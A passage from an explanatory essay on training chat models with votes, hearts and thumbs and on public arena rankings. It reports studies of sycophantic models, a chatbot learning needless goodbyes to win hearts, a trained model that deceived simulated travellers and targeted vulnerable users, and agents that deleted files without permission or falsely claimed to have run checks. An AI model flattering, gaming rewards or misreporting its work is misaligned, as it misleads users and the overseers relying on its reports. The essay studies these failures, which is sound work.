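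This also explains part of the failure on taste. If a judge favors long answers, a model that gives less weight to length will agree with that judge less often. Once the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on arena votes. More training data still didn't help, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this. Some of the disagreement may be an improvement and some may be a difference in taste between people who answer programming questions and people who visit arenas, but agreement scores don't distinguish between the two.

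### From votes to better chat models

Predicting votes is useful to a developer only if it leads to a better chat model. Askell and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary text, then on millions of forum pairs ranked by votes, then on a small set of more specific judgments. With 500 pairs in the last stage, the forum data clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it helped less.

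They also found, to the surprise of some of them, that discarding part of the ranking worked better. They taught the model that the label "good" suits answer A better than "bad" does, and the reverse for answer B, instead of teaching it that A beats B. This raised later accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on the full ranking learns the forum's fine distinctions and then has to unlearn the ones that don't apply elsewhere. An experiment with artificial data appeared to confirm this.

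Wang and colleagues got a similar benefit at a much larger scale. A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained only on the roughly 7,000 careful comparisons in HelpSteer2 picked the correct mathematical answer 69.9% of the time. Training it on forum votes first raised this to 77.2%. When the second stage used 800,000 comparisons instead, the gain on the same test shrank to under 4 points, and some other scores fell slightly. Safety scores did not consistently improve with either dataset. So forum votes help most when careful judgments are scarce, as they usually are.

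The team then trained a chat model twice, with and without the forum stage in its reward model. On the company's own tests, adding the stage raised the score from 56.6 to 64.5 for coding and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing, but only from 70.3 to 71.4 for open-ended questions. These tests follow a method that uses an AI judge, so the higher scores may not mean that people would find the answers more helpful.

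Results from the Stanford pairs are more mixed. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper, used them as its only data on helpfulness. After reinforcement learning, its PaLM 2 S model won 63% of comparisons against a baseline, up from 50%, with a larger model as the judge. Cho and colleagues used the same dataset to train LLaMA 7B by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the chat model on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. An automated judge rated the trained model considerably worse than its starting version, preferring it only 33% of the time on a general set of questions.

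Their vote-based probabilities raised that 33% to 55%. Another version, which ignored the vote counts and softened every label by the same amount, reached 52%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the model less hard towards the preferred answers. The remaining three points are too close to the margin of error to show much about whether the vote counts helped. Ordinary labels did no damage to a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B. The Stanford pairs can evidently help or harm a chat model depending on how a developer trains on them, as one would expect from the overoptimisation curves.

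In Wang and colleagues' work, adding forum votes helped least on questions with no definite answer, which is where developers most need reward models. Developers can now check much of mathematics and coding automatically, and these checks are more accurate than any reward model.

### A model trained on upvotes alone

People wrote nearly all the answers that forum users have voted on, but a chat model's reward model has to judge answers written by machines. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft trained a small model, with about 220 million parameters, only on Stack Exchange upvotes. They then had it score pairs of answers that ChatGPT had written to the same question, one from relevant passages and the other from irrelevant ones. The model gave the answer based on relevant passages the higher score in only 30.9%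 of pairs.

Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so this model had learned a preference that tended to pick the wrong answer. It also did worse than chance on 500 difficult research questions, where at least three people had judged each pair of generated answers. The upvote model agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time. In pairs comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT, the human judges preferred GPT-4 in 94%, and the upvote model agreed with them in 28%.

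Rosset and colleagues blame noise in the votes, the unfamiliar style of generated text and a gap in the data. Stack Exchange users rarely post answers to a completely different question, so a model can learn almost nothing about relevance from the votes. To fill this gap, the researchers added answers from related questions and labelled them as worse. The model became much better at finding the top-voted human answer among distractors, but its agreement with the judges of generated answers fell to 34.2%. Agreement passed 50% only after they added pairs of generated answers, some generated with access to evidence and some without. With all their additions, including deliberately corrupted and combined answers, it reached 66.8%, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%.

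These results are old, and the *WorldPM* models show that a larger model trained on votes from the same site can learn to reject off-topic answers. The smallest of those models is about seven times the size of Microsoft's. But size can't fully explain the difference, because Rosset and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had trained on Stack Exchange, and it was even worse than their small one at finding the top-voted answer. The practical lesson is less dated than the numbers. A reward model can predict votes on human answers reasonably well and still fail on the answers it will have to score in training, and a developer can only find out by testing it on those answers.

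### The crowd's verdict as an answer key

Forum votes can also serve as the correct answers in a test. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and readers give a verdict. Material from the forum overlaps with Commonsense Morality, a test of ethical judgment. Askell and colleagues left the forum out of their training data because a model trained on the verdicts can repeat them from memory. Grading a current chat model this way raises the same problem on a larger scale, because so much of Reddit is on the open web.

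Even without that problem, a single score for agreement says little. Suppose a researcher picks 100 posts in which the crowd blamed the writer and 100 in which it didn't, and compares two chat models (the numbers are invented):

| | Clears a writer the crowd blamed | Blames a writer the crowd cleared | Total disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Model B | 28 | 27 | 55 |

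Both models agree with the crowd 72.5% of the time. Model A's mistakes nearly all favour the person asking, which is what sycophancy would produce. Model B may have different moral standards or may just be bad at the task. A test that used only the posts in the first column would make Model B look sycophantic too, though less so than Model A.

Reddit's verdicts aren't neutral either, because commenters hear only one side of the story and can read each other's verdicts before giving their own. A researcher can avoid depending on them by also giving the model each story rewritten from the other person's point of view. If the model says the narrator did nothing wrong in both versions, it is flattering the narrator.

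VASTU, the set of 75,000 Reddit comments, tests a different skill, which is predicting which comments a particular community approved of. Goyal and colleagues took equal numbers of comments from the top 5% and the bottom 70% of scores in each community. They then measured the chance that a model would rank a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group. Small models that they trained separately on each community reached 0.74. The best result from a general chat model with instructions alone was 0.62, from GPT-4o when it could also see the comment being replied to. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

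With basic instructions, the chat models missed more than 80% of the approved comments. Goyal and colleagues suspect that safety training has taught them to confuse "desirable" with "sanitised". A simpler explanation for some of the misses is that the instructions asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, while half the comments in the test were. A model that took the question literally could be expected to say yes about one time in twenty. The chat models also answered only yes or no, which lowers their scores on this measure. If the scores follow bell curves, limiting the trained model to yes or no would reduce its 0.74 to about 0.68, narrowing the gap but not closing it.

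The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes one by one. Two kinds lower its score equally but differ in what they show about its helpfulness. Often GPT-4o had rejected a short joke, a swear word or a reference that only regulars would get. Those mistakes matter to someone building a feed for that community, but they don't suggest that GPT-4o gives unhelpful answers. In other cases it had approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong, or that fell short of the standards of an expert community such as r/AskHistorians. There the crowd was probably the better judge, and GPT-4o had overrated the same confident tone that misleads paid annotators.

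Even a model that judges quality well couldn't get a perfect score here, because votes also depend on a comment's timing and position, which the text doesn't reveal. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, so current models are being graded on what Reddit users liked then, and those tastes have since changed.

### Which comments Reddit's own answer engine picks

Reddit Answers is an AI search tool that finds old discussions on Reddit, picks comments from them and writes a single answer with quotations. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent the tool 10,000 questions based on real posts, three times each. They downloaded the full discussions behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments, and compared the comments the tool picked with those it didn't.

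The picked comments typically outscored 91% of the comments in their thread, while the others outscored 45%. A rise of one standard deviation in a comment's rank within its thread nearly tripled its odds of selection, which would turn a 10% chance into about 24%. The picked comments appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but 0.5% of the picked ones.

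The tool agrees closely with the crowd, but that agreement is weak evidence of quality here. Early comments had a head start in the voting, and the tool passes that advantage on to new readers. The audit doesn't show whether the tool uses the scores directly or looks for features that voters also like. The pattern held when the researchers checked whether the picked comments were simply more relevant.

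The cases where the tool and the voters differ are easier to learn from. Voters slightly favoured toxic comments. Among comments with similar scores and positions, the tool was less likely to pick the toxic ones, and few people would want that changed. First-person accounts are harder to judge. Voters scored them lower than other comments, and the tool picked them even less often than their scores and positions would predict. It then removed most of the remaining first-person language when it wrote the answers. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments but only 0.06% in the answers. That doesn't matter for a question about tax deadlines, but someone who asks what the first month on a new medication is like may have come to Reddit for first-person accounts.

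Nobody in the audit judged which comments would have helped the asker most, so it doesn't show how often the tool chose badly. Researchers could use the Stanford rule for an easy partial check, taking pairs in which the later comment has the higher score and seeing which one the tool quotes. If it still tends to quote the earlier comment, it's favoring comments that had a head start. If it tends to quote the later one, it's at least following votes that reflect more than posting order.

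## What does a chat model learn from its users' thumbs and hearts?

Forum users vote on answers that other people wrote. A company with a popular chatbot can collect votes on the chatbot's own answers from the people who asked the questions, so it doesn't have to train a reward model on votes for human writing and then apply it to machine writing. The votes are free and keep arriving. But most users never vote, and those who do may be reacting to the mood of the whole conversation rather than the answer they're rating.

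### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a reply to give it a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta trained the chatbot to earn more hearts.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. If a new user's share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. The link is weaker than it sounds, because 10 points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts.

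The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score of each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta had tried that version on users. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the check couldn't show what would happen once it did. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

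Meta then trained three versions of the same chat model. It weighted a helpfulness score at 0.7 and a safety score at 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
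| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts from the same person as independent.

Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward model's score don't mean much, since only the gap between two scores matters in the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean the original version would win roughly 52% of comparisons on helpfulness against the first heart-trained version and 56% against the second, which is a real but modest loss. The helpfulness scores came from a model trained on the choices of hired annotators, so they are also predictions of approval, but from a different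 group of people.

The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as they close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get a heart as an average message. A goodbye usually meant that a pleasant conversation had just ended, but the reward model gave goodbyes themselves a high score, so training made the chatbot say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the heaviest weight on hearts wished them a fantastic day and repeatedly said "bye". Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

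But the goodbyes can't account for many of the extra hearts. The most heavily trained version said "bye" in about 21,000 more replies per million. If each of those was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would have added about 21 hearts per million replies, out of a total gain of 280. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and the best candidate is tone. The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Some of those users may well have been better off with a warmer reply, so it would be wrong to call the whole 28% gain reward hacking. But the experiment didn't separate the users whom the warmth helped from those who merely liked it.

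The researchers preferred the version with a weight of 0.1. They also suggest improving future training by rewarding predicted hearts only in replies that already have a high helpfulness score, so that a needless goodbye would get no reward.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added thumbs to the training of a much more widely used model. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

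OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account on 2 May puts less blame on users' clicks. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

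OpenAI's early assessment was that users' thumbs ratings pushed ChatGPT towards flattery while something else stopped counteracting that push. People often blame the ratings alone. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, which would be needed to separate the two causes.

A small example shows how a modest change in the mix can have a large effect. Suppose that the main reward takes one point off an answer for a needless compliment, and the thumbs reward adds two points for it. If thumbs have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the compliment changes the total by

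−(1 − w) + 2w = 3w − 1

With a weight of 0.2 on thumbs, the compliment lowers the total reward by 0.4 points, so training removes it. If the weight rises to 0.4, the compliment adds 0.2 points, and training spreads it to as many answers as possible. The numbers are invented, but any mix of conflicting rewards has a weight at which training switches from discouraging a behavior to encouraging it, and a developer who tests each change alone may miss it.

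Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that could have held back the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers, and later said this was "the wrong call".

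The A/B test was a weak check mainly because of what it measured, not its size. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs, side-by-side choices between answers and how much people use the product, so a model that had just learned to win thumbs was likely to do well whether or not its answers had improved. User feedback was also useful, since users' reactions were among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend when it decided to withdraw the update.

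OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring that requires asking people again after they know how things turned out.

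### After the rollback

OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the system card, a document about the model's testing, it reported "significant advances" in reducing sycophancy. Many users were unhappy with the result. One wrote that the older version had supported them at the bleakest time in their life, and others said they were "losing a friend overnight", according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, and it began using phrases such as "good question" more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the company's internal tests found no increase in flattery.

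In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update reduced replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The A/B test in April lacked this kind of independent measure, although the measure covers distress and not everyday flattery. Outsiders still can't tell from these results how much weight thumbs have in training.

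Later models still flatter users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. On three sets of questions where a neutral model would agree with the user half the time, it agreed 72–80% of the time. They also gave it 1,591 quarrels from Reddit, each written once from either side. In about a quarter of the quarrels, it told both narrators that they had done nothing wrong, and at least some of those verdicts have to be flattery.

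Models from other companies have the same problem. Anthropic found in 2026 that its model Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Thumbs can't fully explain such widespread flattery, because developers also train models on annotators' choices and a great deal of human writing, both of which can teach a model to agree with people.

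### Why another Meta team kept thumbs at a distance

Meta also runs a service on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger where people chat with AI characters that they or other users have created. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind it. The model's main reward came from hired annotators, who compared replies and picked the more engaging one. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether someone would write again within ten minutes, but judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward for four reasons.

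People react late in a conversation. Suppose a user asks a character to help plan a birthday party, and the character first asks how many guests are coming. The question is useful, but the user saves the thumbs-up for the finished plan, so a model trained on thumbs learns to skip the question and write a long plan straight away.

Users also leave many reactions at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night, so flattery gets undeserved credit. The other chatbot learned to say "bye" from this same habit, which Nie and colleagues link to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

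The balance of positive and negative reactions varies a lot between uses, such as romantic role-playing and making images, so a reward model can predict thumbs fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning which replies are good. It also tends to credit the latest reply for a good mood that earlier turns created.

These last two problems cast some doubt on the heart-reaction study's checks of its reward model. The model scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. But the two replies usually came from different conversations, and hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The model would therefore have ranked some of the pairs correctly just by recognising a companionship chat.

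Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on single, unrelated replies can still choose between two replies to the same message. Accuracy was only 3% lower than with training on pairs. But they built the training data by keeping one random answer from each pair in a public dataset, so good and bad labels were equally common for every kind of question. The model therefore couldn't use the topic to predict the label, whereas it can with real hearts.

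Nie and colleagues still used predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation to help choose the best of several sampled replies as training examples. This optimizes for a weak score less strongly than reinforcement learning does. In a small study, both predictions agreed closely with the main reward model about which versions were better.

### Version 12

Even the annotators' preferences became a misleading guide when Meta optimized too heavily for them. For each new version, the team measured how often the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's. Successful versions won 50–65% of these comparisons on messages from real users. Version 12 won 70.7%, but only 43.7% on messages from internal testers. When Meta tested it on the public for a week, the share of days on which people used the service barely changed (+0.05%), and engagement depth (the amount of use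 among active users) fell by 2.9%.

The 70.7% came from the reward model trained on annotators' judgements, so the failure looks like ordinary overoptimisation rather than a problem with thumbs. The researchers still give it as a further reason to keep thumbs out of reinforcement learning, which makes sense because a noisier score is likely to fail sooner. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and did better, but one failure and three successes are weak evidence for a precise limit, and the same limit may not suit another company's reward model.

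Emoji use had increased in both versions 11 and 12, but version 11 had raised engagement depth by 18.2%, so emojis alone can't explain what went wrong. They were also hard to remove. The team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could no longer reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, a habit that fixing the score doesn't correct.

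Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, but engagement is also a proxy. Suppose four people send 2, 2, 10 and 10 messages in a week, so the average among active users is 6. If a new version drives away the two lighter users, the average rises to 10 although nobody has gained anything. Meta would notice, because it also tracks how many days people use the service. But the two measures together don't show whether the people who stayed were glad of the time they spent. This matters less for an entertainment product than for one that answers questions about medicines.

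Hearts and engagement can reward opposite behaviour. Training on hearts taught one Meta chatbot to close conversations and ask fewer questions, while a reward for continued conversation would favour keeping people talking. A user who has just got what they needed might end the conversation or continue it.

### Simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used other language models to play a chatbot's users and rate its replies with thumbs, because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on vulnerable people to see how badly it would treat them. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. In one setting, the user wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up for encouragement. In another, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking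 software always failed and the user couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the drug users and telling travellers that their bookings had gone through.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the first setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave the other 98% sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

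Averages are almost useless for detecting this. If the vulnerable 2% went from giving a thumbs-up 20% of the time to giving one 90% of the time (invented figures), the overall rate would rise by 1.4 points, and the company would see a slightly more popular product. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the model that had learned to target 2% of its users scored the same as the original.

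The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but tried to talk people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

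Williams and colleagues designed users who would reward harm, so their experiment can't show how many real people do, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The models are also old and small. But the experiment does show that a few such users are enough to teach a model harmful behavior if it can identify them. A chatbot that remembers its users has far more information about them than a one-line description provides.

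### How people rate flattery

Since 2025, researchers have tested how people react to flattering chatbots, without using those reactions to train a model. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o. Half got a version instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Compared with the other half, these participants rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

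The other half talked to a version instructed to treat their behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The result could therefore reflect either a liking for flattery or a dislike of being told off by a machine given only part of the story.

A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In it, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate test, people didn't rate the flattering chatbot's practical advice any higher than the neutral one's.

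The same team ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who used the flattering chatbot found its conversations more helpful throughout than those who used the neutral one. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a thumbs-up button would have recorded every session as a success without detecting the effect on users' satisfaction with their social lives.

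To test how accuracy affects ratings, Naveed and Fain told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. When a user kept pressing a wrong answer, this version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without instructions. But people who discussed public policy with it rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the model without instructions, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. These raters never saw the questions on which it had been more accurate, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. They may have disliked its tone, which the instructions changed along with its willingness to disagree.

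But more flattery doesn't keep earning higher ratings. Naveed and Fain told two further versions to be more agreeable, and these did no better with users than the ordinary one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that people's ratings of quality rose as answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the answers became openly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision, from investing to sharing money. People rated a more sycophantic version of the chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

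The standard version in that experiment was already sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the side the user leaned towards than against it. Its advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together and improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. About four in five of the experts the researchers surveyed had expected such a chatbot's advice to drive people apart.

The experiments suggest that approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls, so votes may not push flattery up without limit. But the peak seems to lie where accuracy has already suffered, and developers may already have reached it. It is an average over many people, though, and a model that adapts to each user can give more flattery to those who enjoy it more, as happened with the simulated 2%. The peak may also shift as users gain experience, since the testers' clicks in April 2025 favoured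 a model that OpenAI withdrew after a weekend of wider use.

Ratings can also fall while a chatbot's effect on people stays the same. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 2,610 people a flattering chatbot and showed some of them a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced people's trust and their desire to return. It did not reliably change how right they thought they had been, or how willing they were to make amends. A company that added such a banner might see fewer thumbs-up and wrongly conclude that its answers had got worse.

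### Whose approval should count?

Han and colleagues have a good argument for listening to users anyway. The usual alternative is to hire annotators, but they follow researchers' guidelines and judge answers to other people's problems, so their judgements may not match what ordinary users care about. For example, OpenAI counted GPT-5's reduced sycophancy as an improvement, and annotators told to penalise flattery would presumably have agreed, but many users noticed that the model had also lost some warmth, and complained.

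Hired annotators are also less consistent than one might expect of experts. Nie and colleagues had three of them judge the same pairs of replies and trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. The reward model's agreement with new unanimous verdicts rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. Its agreement with one annotator picked at random stayed at 59.0%, so single verdicts were too noisy to show that the training had worked. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators do have one advantage over users. The chat model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person.

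Thumbs and hearts seem most useful when models aren't trained on them directly. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and someone can read the conversation to find out what. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts to block the release of a version that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. If a version that wasn't trained to win hearts starts getting fewer of them, users have probably noticed a fault that the other tests missed.

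## What does a ranking by public vote say about a chat model?

People who click thumbs and hearts rate one company's chatbot, and outsiders rarely see the results. An arena compares rival models using public votes and publishes a ranking. The best-known one began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. A high place on its leaderboard is good advertising, so developers have a reason to optimise for its votes.

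### From a prompt to a published rating

On Arena, visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models, much as they do on Compar:IA, the French government's site. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of this feedback with developers to help them improve their models.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena counted a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, so every tie pulled the two models' ratings closer. Arena also fixed the score of one older model at 1,114 and placed the others relative to it.

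According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a new model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the rating is typically off by about 11 points through luck. Arena has therefore published a "rank spread" beside each rank since November 2025, showing the best and worst places the model could hold within the margins of error. A model in fifth place might have a spread from second to ninth.

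In May 2026 Arena also began to count votes from chats that start with a single model and become contests between two models partway through. It had been converting 10% of its ordinary single-model chats in this way. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that visitors in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings. Position isn't a problem on every site, since model A won 49.94% of decisive votes on Compar:IA.

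### A business with 82 million votes

In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation. Over about the same period its annualised revenue grew from $30 million to more than $100 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

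The revenue comes partly from companies whose models Arena ranks. Arena has sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025. Roof and Drew list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. These sales don't mean that a customer can buy a higher rank, and outsiders can check part of the ranking because Arena publishes its code for it and a fraction of its data. But Arena writes the rules that the big developers compete under, and it would lose a lot if they stopped taking part.

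Arena has started to measure more than votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web search. Arena counted 160,480 such tasks in one week. The agent ranking combines several signals, including whether the agent completed the task and whether the user praised it or complained. In October the company added an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. The index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Arena found agents that deleted files without permission and agents that claimed to have run checks they never ran. A voter who sees only the finished work could easily approve of an agent that made such a false claim.

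These signals are proxies too, and Arena has already had to correct some of them. Until September 2026, its "steerability" score rewarded an agent for fixing a mistake right after the user pointed it out. An agent could therefore earn points only after making a mistake, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to earn them. The score for using the command line had a similar fault until October.

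Since July 2026 Arena has also offered rankings in which reward models trained on millions of past votes score the answers. This is cheap and fast, but it uses predicted approval in place of people's actual votes, as developers do in training. A chat model that has learned to exploit one reward model may also score well with another trained on similar votes.

### Bold text and long answers

Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*, 2026) ran a small arena in the autumn of 2026, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. This doesn't prove that voters reward length, because better models may write longer answers.

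LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control to separate the two. It adds the differences in presentation to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)))

Here a and b are the models' ratings. Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the number of bold phrases, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is the strength of the link between that feature and winning. A computer estimates the ratings and the γs together. Because every model has its own rating, the γ for bold text won't be high just because good models use a lot of it. It depends on whether a model does better than usual when its answer has more bold text, relative to its opponent's, than usual.

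LMSYS controlled for length, headers, bold text and list items. The adjusted ranking has been the default view since May 2025.

Zilinskas and colleagues applied a similar method to 137,113 French votes on 116 models. The table shows the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
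| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

The figures mostly shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more headings, lists and bold phrases than a short one, so the figure for a feature tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. At 19%, bold text would give an answer a 54% chance of beating an equally good one, an advantage worth about 30 rating points. At 11%, the chance is just under 53% and the advantage about 18 points.

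Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. Varied vocabulary had the strongest association in the full analysis, at 16.8%. Readers can notice it only by reading, so voters were evidently not just glancing at the layout. On Arena in 2024, by contrast, length had by far the largest coefficient and bold text the smallest. The two studies scale the differences differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to apply one site's correction to another.

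Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS 120B, which came first in the clinicians' votes despite its safety failures, fell 48 places. Formatting may have helped it with the clinicians too, but nobody has tested that.

The rankings adjusted for presentation agreed no better with outside benchmarks than the raw ranking did, though they should have if presentation were only a distraction.

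### When presentation is part of the answer

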